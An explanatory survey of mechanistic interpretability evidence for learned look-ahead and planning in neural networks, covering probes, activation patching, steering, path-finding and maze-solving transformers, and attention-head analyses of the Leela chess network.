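# Mechanistic evidence of learned look-ahead and planning inside neural networks

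## What look-ahead, planning and retargeting mean, and how researchers test for them

Neural networks that play games, cross mazes or write text produce one move, step or word at a time. Training favours good outputs without specifying how the network should produce them. Researchers who study learned look-ahead and planning try to find out whether a network that performs well works out future steps before choosing the present one, or applies many learned rules of thumb to the current state.

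Whether a network plans matters for predicting its behavior, because a network that works out consequences may act competently in situations where rules fitted to its training data would fail. It also matters for correcting that behavior. If a network holds its goal in one place, an edit there might change what the whole system pursues. A proposal to align AI by retargeting its search relies on this possibility, which is also a concern in the theory of learned optimizers.

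Good play alone does not show that a network looks ahead, so the evidence has to come from inside the network. Human players and hand-written chess engines look ahead, but Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that a network could instead learn to favour a knight fork (one knight attacking two pieces at once) purely from its shape on the board. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) raise the same doubt about an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and does better with extra time to compute. The agent behaves like a planner, but some other mechanism could produce that behaviour in the environments where researchers have observed it.

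### Three claims of rising strength

A network *looks ahead* when it uses an internal representation of a future step to choose the present one, even if it considers only one line of future steps. It *plans* when it also forms a sequence of future actions, evaluates that sequence by its predicted consequences, and acts on the result. It *searches* when it also generates several candidate plans and compares them before choosing. Jenner and colleagues distinguish look-ahead from search in their own work, because their chess experiments follow one line of play and do not test whether the network compares several.

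Planning needs the most careful definition, because the usual one in reinforcement learning (training by reward) presupposes a world model, an explicit component that predicts how the environment will respond to an action. The game-playing system MuZero, for instance, runs a tree search over such a model. "Model-free" agents have no such component, so the usual definition would rule them out before anyone ran an experiment. Bush and colleagues relax it and require only that the agent predict the consequences of its actions somehow. On their account an agent plans if it meets three conditions:

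1. It forms plans, meaning sequences of potential future actions.
2. It evaluates those plans by predicting their consequences.
3. The plans influence what it does.

This definition of planning is close to how neuroscientists and classical AI researchers use the word. Classical AI also treats planning as a search problem, and much of the literature does not clearly separate the two. But an agent can plan without searching. For example, an agent that forms one plan, predicts that it will fail and repairs it meets all three conditions for planning without comparing rival plans.

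The second condition, evaluation, is harder to test than the others. Researchers can show that a plan exists by reading it out, and that actions depend on it by editing it, but no single edit isolates evaluation. Bush and colleagues instead look for indirect signs of it, such as a plan that leads to a dead end and then changes before the agent moves. Research on language models uses two separate terms. Forward planning means forming a representation of a later word before the model has to produce it, and backward planning means choosing the words in between so that they lead to that word.

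### A goal that one edit can replace

Whether a network looks ahead is a separate question from whether anyone could point it at a different goal. In a toy example, two agents both walk to the top right cell of a five-by-five grid.

The first agent stores the coordinates of its goal, (5, 5), and compares them with its own position. If the goal is in another column, it moves sideways towards it; once the columns match, it moves up or down. The second agent stores no coordinates, only a table with one entry for each of the 25 cells ("in this cell, go right"), and the entries happen to lead to the top right. If the entries match the first agent's moves, both agents behave identically, so researchers can't tell them apart by watching them.

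Editing the agents reveals the difference between them. Overwriting the first agent's stored goal with (1, 5), the top left cell, makes it walk there from anywhere on the grid. The second agent has no stored goal to overwrite, so making it take the same routes to the top left requires rewriting all 25 entries. Rewriting only the five in the top row would also get it there, but from most cells it would detour through the right-hand column. Rewriting a single entry causes a local fault. If the entry for the middle cell of the top row is changed from "right" to "left", an agent that starts in that cell or to its left in the same row moves back and forth forever, while its routes from every other cell stay the same.

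The first agent is *goal-parameterized*: it reads its goal from an identifiable internal variable, separate from the machinery that works out how to reach that goal. It is also *retargetable*, because it competently pursues a different goal when only that variable changes. A trained network may fall in between. For example, a third agent could have four memorized tables, one per corner, and a switch that selects among them. Flipping the switch redirects the agent between corners, which looks like retargeting, but the switch has no setting for the centre of the grid. The most informative edit therefore sets the variable to a goal that did not occur in training.

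Retargeting and look-ahead are separate properties, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The first agent can be retargeted, but it only compares two positions and represents no future steps, so it will walk into a wall placed in its way. An agent could also trace its memorized route several cells forward and check it for obstacles, yet have no goal that anyone could swap.

### Where the edits go

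Real networks do not label their variables, so researchers work with *activations*, the numbers that a network computes on the way from input to output. It computes them in *layers*, each of which takes the results of earlier layers as its input. Many of the networks in this field are transformers, which divide the input into positions: pieces of text in a language model, the 64 squares of the board in the chess network of Jenner and colleagues. Each position has its own running list of numbers, the *residual stream*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, describe it as a shared channel that the network's components read from and write to. Leaving aside some rescaling, each layer adds two contributions:

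$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. The attention term sums the outputs of several *attention heads*, which move information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights over the positions it can draw on and copies in a weighted mix of their contents. A large weight on the square of a future move, when the head is updating the square of the present move, is a possible route for look-ahead. The MLP term transforms each position separately. At the end, the network computes a score, or *logit*, for every possible output and converts the logits into probabilities. The Sokoban and maze agents have no attention heads, but the same methods work on their layers and activations.

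### Probes

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen piece of information from a network's activations. The common form, a linear probe, learns a vector $w_k$ for each possible answer $k$ (say, "the next box to leave this square will go left") and computes the score $w_k^\top g$ from the activations $g$. High accuracy on new examples shows that the information can be recovered from the activations, but not that the network uses it.

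The toy agent with the single table never computes which cell it will occupy in three steps, but a linear probe could still predict that cell perfectly from an encoding with one unit per cell. The agent's current cell fixes its entire route, and the probe learns the routes from its own training examples. The same can happen with any competent agent, since its future depends on its present in regular ways. Barez and colleagues add that activations may also hold "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later computation uses.

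Baselines can reveal some cases where the probe is working out the answer itself. Jenner and colleagues train the same kind of probe on a randomly initialized copy of their network, and Bush and colleagues give theirs the raw observation in place of the activations. If the probe does about as well there, it is working out the answer itself. (On the toy agent it would do exactly as well, because the raw observation is the agent's cell.) *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, adds a stricter check called strong decodability, which requires the probe to work without retraining on inputs that the researchers have altered. It gives the example of a probe for the target object's position that may have learned to find red mugs, because the target was a red mug in every training scene.

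Even a probe that passes every check shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) measured this difference for a probe that reads truthfulness from the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The study broke the activations down into *features*, learned units that each stand for something recognizable, and removed them in sets of equal size. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped the model's output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. A probe's failure is also inconclusive, because the network may hold the information in a form too complicated for a simple probe to read. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) therefore leaves the question of which properties a model uses to causal methods.

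### Patching and ablation

*Activation patching* replaces one activation with its value from a run on another input, to measure how much the output depends on that activation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Researchers save the model's activations on the Louvre prompt, then run the model on the Colosseum prompt with one activation replaced by its saved value, and measure how far the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, a large shift suggests that the activation relates to the landmark rather than to grammar or to the text being in English. For chess, the pair is a position and a slightly altered copy in which a different move is best.

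Putting a "corrupted" activation into a clean run tests whether the original activation was necessary for the behaviour, while putting a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. These tests can give different results when two components hold the same future move. If either component is enough, corrupting only one changes nothing, and a researcher who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the future move is irrelevant. If the network needs both, restoring only one doesn't restore the behaviour, even though corrupting either breaks it.

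*Ablation* removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero. It is simpler and blunter, since it wipes out everything the component carried, and it can push the network into states that never arise in normal use. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer patching in most situations for these reasons. Either method can also understate a component's importance, because other components sometimes take over when it fails. In one study that they cite, the backups made up for about 70% of the loss. A targeted form of ablation removes only what a probe has found, by subtracting the part of the activation $h$ that lies along the probe's direction $w$:

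$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

If subtracting the information lowers performance, the network was probably using it, although the subtraction may have damaged something else. If performance doesn't fall, the network may have relied on a second copy of the information elsewhere.

A positive patching result can mislead, because a patch can change the output by activating a pathway that is dormant in normal operation. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists this problem in its review of earlier work, along with the finding that results depend on the replacement value and the measure of success. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers who make causal claims from patching should explicitly state their assumption that no such pathway was activated.

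### Steering

*Steering* changes a network's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it runs; the weights stay as training left them. In the simplest version the vector comes straight from a probe. Bush and colleagues add $w_k$ to the activations at one square of the Sokoban board,

$$g' = g + \alpha\, w_k$$

with $\alpha = 1$ in their main experiments, to make the agent represent that square as belonging to class $k$. The strength needs tuning. With a small $\alpha$ nothing much happens, and with a large one the activations leave the range that the network can handle, and the steering fails. As a control they add vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar length.

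A probe tests whether a representation is present in a network, while steering tests whether the network uses it. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls the combination strictly stronger than either test alone. Either test can succeed where the other fails. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports vectors that made language models carry out a task with over 90% accuracy, even though translating those vectors into words produced nothing coherent. Successful steering also shows only that a direction can change the behaviour, not that the network normally relies on it.

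When researchers test for planning by editing a network's internal representations, the kind of change in behavior matters more than its size. Adding a vector that raises the score for "left" will make an agent go left whether or not it plans. It is much stronger evidence of planning if researchers edit the representation of a distant step and the agent changes its earlier moves to suit, even though they didn't edit those moves directly. To test for retargeting, researchers edit only the representation of the goal and count how often the agent reaches the new goal.

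### Reading a drop in log-odds

Patching and ablation need a measure of how far the output has moved. The chess experiments use the *log-odds* of the correct move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives it. At 50% the odds are 1 to 1 and the log-odds are 0. A drop of 1.5 multiplies the odds by $e^{-1.5}$, about 0.22, so they become 0.22 to 1 and the probability falls to 0.22/1.22, or 18%. The same drop takes away fewer percentage points when the network starts out nearly certain:

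| Probability before the edit | After a drop of 0.5 | After a drop of 1.5 | After a drop of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13% | 5% | 1% |
| 50% | 38% | 18% | 5% |
| 90% | 85% | 67% | 31% |
| 99% | 98% | 96% | 83% |

The logarithmic scale suits transformers because their components add their outputs to the residual stream, and the logits depend roughly linearly on that stream. A component therefore tends to shift a logit by a similar amount whatever the other components are doing, while its effect on the probability varies much more. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the initial probability.

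However, a drop in log-odds doesn't show whether an edit was precise, because anything that damages the network tends to lower the log-odds of the correct move. A drop of 1.5 is evidence of look-ahead only if the edit changes a representation of a future move and comparable edits elsewhere barely change the output.

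## Small transformers trained to find paths

Researchers understand learned look-ahead best in small transformers that find paths through graphs. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a network that finds paths through trees. A tree is a set of numbered nodes connected by one-way edges. The root has no parent, and every other node has exactly one. Nodes without children are leaves.

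Each tree had 16 nodes, with at most two children per node. The prompt listed the edges in random order, then named a leaf as the goal, then the root. The network had to output the nodes on the path from root to goal, one at a time. It had six layers with one attention head each, and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones. It can't have memorized the answers, since the paper's formula gives about 2 × 10²⁰ possible trees.

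The first step is usually the hardest. The network has to choose the child of the root that has the goal somewhere beneath it, perhaps many edges down, and it has to do this in a single pass through its six layers, without writing out intermediate steps.

### Climbing from the goal

The network solves this by working backwards. Take a smaller tree, with 7 as the root and 6 as the goal:

```
        7
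      /   \
     2     5
    / \   / \
   9   4 1   8
      / \
     3   6
```

The correct output is 2, then 4, then 6. In layer 1 the head copies the source of every edge to the position of its target, so that a single position now holds the whole edge 4→6. It also copies the goal into the final position of the prompt, where the network makes its prediction. The heads in the later layers, which Brinkmann and colleagues call *deduction heads*, then climb one edge per layer:

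| Layer | Edge that the head matches | Node it adds at the final position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 6 (the goal) |
| 2 | 4→6 | 4 |
| 3 | 2→4 | 2 |
| 4 | 7→2 | 7 (the current node) |

The climb has now reached the current node, so the next step is 2, the node just below it on the path. The network outputs 2 and runs again from its first layer with 2 as the current node. This time the climb ends one layer earlier, and the network outputs 4.

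By working up from the goal, the network avoids having to compare alternatives, because each node has only one parent. Working down from the root, it would have to choose a branch wherever a node has two children. Ma and Sojoudi (2026) make the same point about trees in general in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, where they describe the need for genuine search as "largely absent".

Six layers allow a climb of at most five edges. For longer paths the network runs extra climbs in parallel at *register tokens*, positions such as commas whose own content the task doesn't need. If the final position holds the last part of the path and a register token holds an earlier part that ends where the last part begins, a later layer can join them. (The Sokoban agent also builds its paths from more than one end.)

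The network chooses these extra segments without using the goal, although they look a little like candidate plans. The register tokens start climbing the tree before the goal appears in the prompt, and a given position usually starts from the same node regardless of the tree. Position 36, for instance, mostly starts from node 6 and switches only if that node hasn't appeared yet or is a leaf.

When climbing and merging both fall short, the last two layers apply a heuristic that raises the scores of the current node's children that have children of their own and lowers the scores of leaves. At node 2 in the example, this favours 4 over 9, regardless of which leads to the goal. This is a reasonable guess on long paths, because a 16-node tree with a long path has few nodes left for side branches.

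### Testing the climb

Probes support the first part of this account. A probe at the position of an edge's target can't recover the edge from the input to layer 1 (an F1 score of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1), but recovers it perfectly from that layer's output. The F1 score for recovering the goal at the path positions also rises from 0.03 at the input to 1.00 at the output.

The main causal test is *causal scrubbing*, which swaps in an activation that should make no difference if the account is right. If layer 3 really writes "the node two edges above the goal", then its output from any other tree with node 2 in that place should serve equally well in the example tree, even if the goal and everything below node 2 are different. Brinkmann and colleagues scored the swaps by how much of the network's performance survived,

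$$\frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}}$$

where $L$ is the loss (the prediction error) and "random" means a model that gives every output the same score. For paths of up to five edges the result was close to 100%. On longer paths the account still fitted the first four layers, but scrubbing the last two made the network confidently wrong.

They also patched the register tokens after layer 4 with activations from other trees. This had no effect on paths of up to four edges, hardly any at five, and a significant effect on longer paths, where, on this account, the model has to merge segments. The patches didn't fully determine the answer even on these longer paths, which the guess about leaves partly explains.

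This is strong evidence of look-ahead, because the network represents later nodes on the path before it outputs the first one, and its choice depends on them. The evidence for planning in the full sense is weaker, because a chain built by following parents back from the goal is always correct, so the network doesn't need to evaluate it. The detailed analysis also covers only prompts that list the edges from the leaves upwards, although training used random orders. Brinkmann and colleagues report preliminary signs of similar mechanisms in other orders, with different register tokens.

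### A goal that comes with the prompt

The network is goal-parameterized, meaning that if someone changes the goal in the prompt from 6 to 8, it outputs a path to 8. Any network that succeeds at this task has to read the goal from the prompt, because the goal varied across training examples. The analysis adds that layer 1 copies the goal to the final position and the deduction heads work from that copy.

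Overwriting the copy of the goal with another leaf would probably redirect the climb. The causal tests don't include that edit, and it would reveal little about new goals, since typing the leaf into the prompt has the same effect. An inner node such as 4 would be a better test, because every training goal was a leaf. The deduction heads should be able to climb from it, since register tokens already start from inner nodes, but it is unknown whether the network would stop on reaching 4. A goal such as "visit both 3 and 8" couldn't be written into the copy at all, because the copy holds the name of one node and the mechanism that uses it finds that node's ancestors.

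The training data forced this network to keep its goal separate from the rest of its computation, so the case also doesn't show whether a network trained towards one fixed goal would do the same.

### How depth limits the path

A network that follows one edge per layer can't follow a path with more edges than it has layers. It can search further by merging the results of searches from different nodes. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) found that six-layer transformers learned to do this when trained to pick the next step in directed graphs without loops, where a node can have several parents. For each node, they store a set of nodes reachable from it. Each layer merges these sets, so a set can double in size per layer. The analysis identified this algorithm in the trained networks but not in an untrained control.

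Ma and Sojoudi give the theoretical counterpart. They construct weights with which a transformer of $k$ layers ($k \geq 3$) can check, before each move, whether a child leads to the goal within a horizon of

$$1 + 2^{k-3}$$

edges. At six layers that is 9 edges, against 5 for a network that climbs one edge per layer. At twelve it is 513 against 11. This proves that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. Their proof about learning covers a two-layer network with a fixed first layer, which writes out its search, dead ends included, as it goes.

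Trained networks fall short of the ceiling. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, a network trained on problems that needed up to 12 steps of look-ahead could also solve problems that needed 13 or 14, but none that needed more. Its training problems did not require merging the largest sets available. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) reports a sharper drop in accuracy for a three-layer transformer that chained facts together, from 100% at three steps to 46.1% at four and 25.1% at five. The theory predicted errors at four steps, because three layers can handle that many only if the facts come in a favourable order.

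With the number of layers fixed at eight, training also succeeded less often as the graphs grew. When the graph size was fixed, larger networks did not learn the task more reliably. All of these networks were tiny compared with language models, so the result may not hold for much larger ones.

The depth limit applies to what a network can work out before it produces an output. If it can write down intermediate steps, each step gives it another pass through its layers. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that even a one-layer transformer can then learn to find paths in trees, both from goal to root and from root to goal. But the network does much of this path-finding through the steps it writes, so success is weak evidence of look-ahead inside the network.

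### Shortest paths from distances

A network can also find paths without tracing them. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to output shortest paths in graphs of 3 to 10 nodes. The edges ran both ways and loops were allowed, so tracing a path from either end could require choosing between branches. After training on about a million examples, the networks reached 99.42% accuracy on unseen graphs, while one-layer networks failed.

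Some of these paths were several edges long, but a two-layer network that climbed the way Brinkmann's does would cover only one edge. Cohen and colleagues propose that their network gives each edge of the graph a set of coordinates, with similar coordinates for edges that are close together, and then moves greedily towards the target. They turned this method into an algorithm, Spectral Line Navigation, which runs without a neural network.

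The coordinates come from the *line graph*, which has one node for every edge of the original and connects two of them if the edges share an endpoint. Let $A$ be the table of those connections (1 for connected, 0 for not), and $D$ the diagonal table of how many connections each has. The algorithm takes the eigenvectors of

$$\bar L = D^{-1/2}(D - A)D^{-1/2}$$

that belong to the smallest non-zero eigenvalues, and reads each edge's coordinates from them. For a chain of four nodes, a–b–c–d, the first such eigenvector gives the edges a–b, b–c and c–d the coordinates 0.71, 0 and −0.71. Suppose the current node is b and the target is d. The algorithm compares the two edges at b with the one edge at d, finds that b–c is nearer (a distance of 0.71 against 1.41), and moves to c. On a longer chain it would make the same comparison, and the nodes in between would never appear in it as steps.

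Three observations link the trained networks to this algorithm. In the second layer, some heads attend mainly to edges at the current node and others to edges at the target. The distances between the networks' edge representations resemble the distances between the algorithm's coordinates, with a cosine similarity of about 0.91 to 0.93 for networks with one, two or four heads and 0.83 for eight. Finally, the algorithm seems to need at least as many dimensions as the graph has edges. The graphs here have up to 45 edges, and networks with 64 dimensions learned the task, while one with 32 learned it only after Cohen and colleagues limited the graphs to 25 edges.

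This is good circumstantial evidence, but it's weaker than Brinkmann's. Nobody edited an edge's representation to see whether the path changed, and a network could run short of dimensions under many algorithms. The algorithm's own accuracy of 99.32% relied on adjusting the number of eigenvectors. One was enough for roughly 80% of graphs, and for the others Cohen and colleagues increased the number, apparently until the algorithm found the shortest path. A network couldn't choose the number this way because it doesn't have the correct path to check against.

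Even so, the proposal shows that finding paths doesn't require search. A greedy rule with good distances gets nearly every small graph right without listing future steps or comparing routes. The training data also matters. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, networks trained on ordinary random graphs did poorly once a problem needed about five steps of look-ahead, because problems on such graphs rarely need more than one or two. The same architecture learned a general method only when shortcuts could not solve the training problems.

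### Maps inside maze-solving transformers

Research on mazes has focused more on whether a network represents the maze's layout than on how it chooses a route. The transformers studied read a maze as text that lists which cells connect, then gives a start and a target. (The maze-solving agent discussed later is a convolutional network.) In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes on the activations at a single position, the marker that comes just before the path, and could reconstruct nearly all the walls of a maze from them. They also found an attention head that attends to the cells one legal step away from the current one.

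Their evidence was correlational, and some networks in their sweep solved mazes without any map that a linear probe could decode. A decodable map also didn't guarantee legal moves. On one set of 6×6 mazes, their best network reached the target 99.2% of the time but kept to open passages in only 84.0% of mazes, so in about one maze in seven it reached the target by going through a wall.

Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) ran the missing causal test in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features, only a few of them active at once, and found features for individual connections between cells. Attention heads in the first layer build each feature by gathering information about the connection's two cells into one position, much as layer 1 does with edges in Brinkmann's network. When they switched on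 the feature for a connection that the maze didn't have, the network could route its path through that connection. This worked in 35% of cases in the network they call Stan.

Switching connections on worked better than switching them off, partly because Stan failed on the mazes used to test removal even without any edits. Those mazes had one more connection than any in its training data. The successful edits show that these networks use their maps. The edits changed the maze but not the target, so they don't test retargeting. They also don't show how the later layers turn a map into a route.

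More recent work has tested general-purpose language models on mazes without examining their internals. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini-2.5-Flash, prompted to reason step by step, solved 80–86% of small mazes given as lists of connections but only 16–34% of those drawn as grids of characters. Li, Zhu and colleagues conclude that such models lack a robust spatial map. The gap could also come from trouble reading the grid, which behavioural tests alone can't rule out.

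## Look-ahead in the Leela chess network

Researchers built most of the path-finding transformers to study them. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a chess engine built to win games. Jenner and colleagues chose it to find out whether look-ahead also arises in a network that wasn't trained to demonstrate it.

The engine combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, a hand-written program that tries out sequences of moves and uses the network to decide which ones to explore. Jenner and colleagues studied the network without the search program. The network takes a single position and gives a probability for every legal move in one forward pass through its layers, so any look-ahead has to happen inside those layers.

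The network plays well even without search. Jenner and colleagues report that a bot using only the move probabilities of a slightly smaller Leela network reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far above most amateurs but below the best humans. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) ran the larger network itself on Lichess, with some randomness in its first five moves. Its ratings ranged from 2099 to 2306, depending on the time control.

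### One position for each square

The network is a transformer with 15 layers, 24 attention heads per layer and 109 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2 language model. Each of the 64 squares has its own residual stream of 768 numbers. Attention heads can move information between any two squares in either direction, whereas in most language models a token can receive information only from itself and earlier tokens.

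The network's input includes what stands on each square. It also lists, for each square, the squares that some type of piece could reach from there in one move, so the network doesn't have to learn the geometry of the board from scratch.

The network scores each move using the final activations at only two squares, the one the piece leaves (the source) and the one where it lands (the target). This led Jenner and colleagues to guess that the network also stores *future* moves on the squares involved in them, so they looked there. A second output, the value head, uses the same 15 layers to estimate the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss.

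Before studying the network, the researchers fine-tuned it to work without the history of the game. The original takes earlier positions as input along with the current one, so they would have had to invent a history for every board they altered. The fine-tuned network played as strongly as the original.

### Training on the results of a search

Leela learned to pick moves by predicting the outcome of tree search. In the training games, the search program explored many continuations before each move and counted how often it visited each possible first move. It visited a move more often if the network already favoured it, or if the positions that followed looked good. Sandmann and colleagues describe the training target as each move's share of these visits. If $N(m)$ is the number of visits to move $m$ and $p(m)$ is the probability that the network gives it, training minimizes

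$$-\sum_m \frac{N(m)}{N_{\text{total}}}\,\ln p(m)$$

Suppose the search visits a knight sacrifice in 720 of 800 tries because it leads to checkmate two moves later. The network should then give the sacrifice a probability of 90% in one pass, without running the search, even though the move immediately loses a knight.

Look-ahead helps a network predict this target, because the visit counts depend on what happens several moves later. But a network can also lower its error without looking ahead, by learning which features of a position tend to go with successful sacrifices. The training signal came from a program that explicitly looks ahead (the version in these studies learned from searches that used an earlier network), so Leela had an example of look-ahead to imitate. The Sokoban agent learned from reward alone, which makes it a better test of whether look-ahead can arise without such an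 example.

### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

Jenner and colleagues did not expect Leela to look ahead in every position, since even human players judge many positions at a glance. They started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with a single winning move and a *principal variation*, the best sequence of moves for both sides. They count each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the first player's second turn.

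Their main example is a puzzle in which White gives up a knight to force checkmate:

1. White moves the knight to g6.
2. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn.
3. White moves the rook from d4 to h4, which is checkmate.

To find puzzles that were hard to solve by rules of thumb, the researchers used a much weaker network with 390,000 parameters. They kept a puzzle only if this network gave each of the winning side's moves a probability of at most 10%, while Leela gave each at least 50%. The weak network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was close to forced. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set.

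Because of this selection, the results apply only to tactical positions with one clear line that Leela gets right, and they do not measure how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary play. Jenner and colleagues needed solved puzzles because they had to know which future moves to look for; if Leela gets a puzzle wrong, it might be following any of many wrong lines. This excludes puzzles in which Leela's last layers override a correct solution, which Sandmann and colleagues later studied.

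The selection also favours sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, as in the example, compared with 47% of the original set. The effects that Jenner and colleagues found are generally much stronger in these same-square puzzles than in the rest, so averages over all the selected puzzles mostly reflect sacrifices.

### Boards with one small change

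To find an altered board for patching, Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept a candidate only if it cut Leela's probability for the original best move to below 10% while lowering the weak network's log-odds for that move by no more than 0.2. They then chose the remaining board that changed the weak network's preferences least.

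Jenner and colleagues chose changes to the position that the weak network barely responds to, so that patching would focus on whatever makes Leela better than that network. An obvious change, such as a new enemy pawn guarding g6, would alter the output of almost any chess network, and patching would then pick up simple rules about guarded squares. Look-ahead could plausibly explain Leela's advantage, but so could a larger store of patterns.

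### The square where the rook will land

Jenner and colleagues patched one square in one layer at a time and measured how far the log-odds of the correct move fell. In the example, the altered square is h6, and patching it has the largest effect in the early layers, when the two runs still differ mainly there. In the last layers, patching g6 has the largest effect, because the network uses that square's activations to score the knight move. Any chess network with this design would probably show both effects, whether or not it looked ahead.

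In the middle layers, however, h4 becomes important because the rook will land there on the third move, even though the network is still choosing the first. Across the whole set, patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowers the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%.

The baseline for comparison is the largest effect in each puzzle among the other 61 squares, excluding the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves. It averaged only 0.55, which would lower a probability of 50% to 37%. This baseline is demanding because it uses the most sensitive square in every puzzle. The results are similar when the effect is measured on the value head's log-odds of winning.

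### An attention head that links h4 to g6

If the network uses the rook move on h4 to choose the knight move, information has to get from h4 to g6, where it can affect the knight move's score. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the network's 360 attention heads in turn, and L12H12, the twelfth head in layer 12, had a much larger average effect than any other.

Like every head, L12H12 has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest weight carries information from the third move's target to the first move's target (from h4 to g6 in the example). Jenner and colleagues describe this as moving information "backward in time". The head's position in layer 12 fits the patching results, in which the most important square shifts from h4 around layers 10 and 11 to g6 after layer 12.

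When the researchers set this single weight to zero, the correct move's log-odds fell by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero all at once had a much smaller effect, so general damage to the network can't explain the drop.

L12H12 can't be the only route, since removing its weight between the first and third target squares had a smaller effect in most puzzles. When the first and second moves land on different squares, removing that weight does less harm than removing the other 4,095. Jenner and colleagues suggest the head may do a different job in those positions.

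### Heads that follow the movement of pieces

L12H12 could explain how information about a future move reaches the present one, but not how the network works out that the future move is good. Jenner and colleagues looked for part of the answer in heads whose attention follows the moves of a particular chess piece. A "knight head", for example, mostly connects squares a knight's move apart. By inspecting attention patterns, they identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread across all the layers.

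They suspected that the network uses these heads to compute what a piece could do once it reaches its future square. To test this, they stopped the heads for the piece making the third move from carrying information out of that move's target square. In the example, the rook heads could no longer carry information from h4 to any square except back to d4. Keeping that connection meant the network could still represent the rook move but had less access to its consequences.

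The experiment used only puzzles with lines longer than three moves, where the third move still has consequences to work out. The example ends in mate on the third move, so it illustrates the method but wasn't part of the test. The log-odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking information from a random square, had little effect.

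These controls make the result fairly specific, since the damage depends on both the future square and the piece that will stand there. This result is also the closest the chess experiments come to showing that the network evaluates a plan. But the experiment doesn't identify what the network computes about the future position, such as whether it is mate or wins a queen. The same heads probably also track simpler information, such as which squares a piece attacks now.

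### Reading out the third move

The last line of evidence is a probe that reads the third move from the network's activations. Jenner and colleagues modelled it on L12H12. Instead of scoring a fixed list of answers, it takes the first move's target $t_1$ and scores every square $y$ as a possible target of the third move:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \text{softmax}_y\left(h_y^\top U^\top V h_{t_1} + c\right)$$

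Here $h_y$ is the residual stream at square $y$, and training sets the matrices $U$ and $V$ and the constant $c$. The softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. In the example, the probe compares the activations at g6 with those at every square and should give h4 the highest score. A second probe of the same form then starts from h4 to predict the square the rook will come from, d4.

Jenner and colleagues trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. After layer 12, the first probe predicted the third move's target square in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a randomly initialized copy of Leela. Sandmann and colleagues reapplied the selection rules and obtained 23,601 puzzles and a similar accuracy of 90%.

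The gap between 92% and 15% shows that training made the third move easy for a probe to find, but not that the network had already chosen it. The network might only represent which squares the rook can reach and which of them would give check, and the probe could learn to combine these facts into a prediction. The accuracy also depends on the choice of puzzles, because Jenner and colleagues kept only lines in which each move was predictable.

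The probe is more persuasive alongside the patching results, which show that the network's choice depends on the square where the probe finds the third move. The edits in this study only remove information, so they show that the correct move depends on h4, but not that the network would plan around a different third move. A stronger test would write a different third move into the activations and check whether Leela switches to a first move that prepares it.

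### Lines of five and seven moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to longer lines in the same network. Cruz also sorted the puzzles by where the moves land. Each new target square gets the next number, so the example puzzle, with moves to g6, g6 and h4, has the type 112. For lines of three moves, four types are possible in the selected puzzles, and patching the attention heads gives different results for each:

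| Type | What happens | Heads with a strong effect |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player then moves elsewhere | L12H12 |
| 111 | The opponent captures that piece, and the player recaptures on the same square | L11H10 and L11H13 |
| 122 | The opponent moves elsewhere, and the player captures the piece that moved | none |
| 123 | The three moves land on different squares | none |

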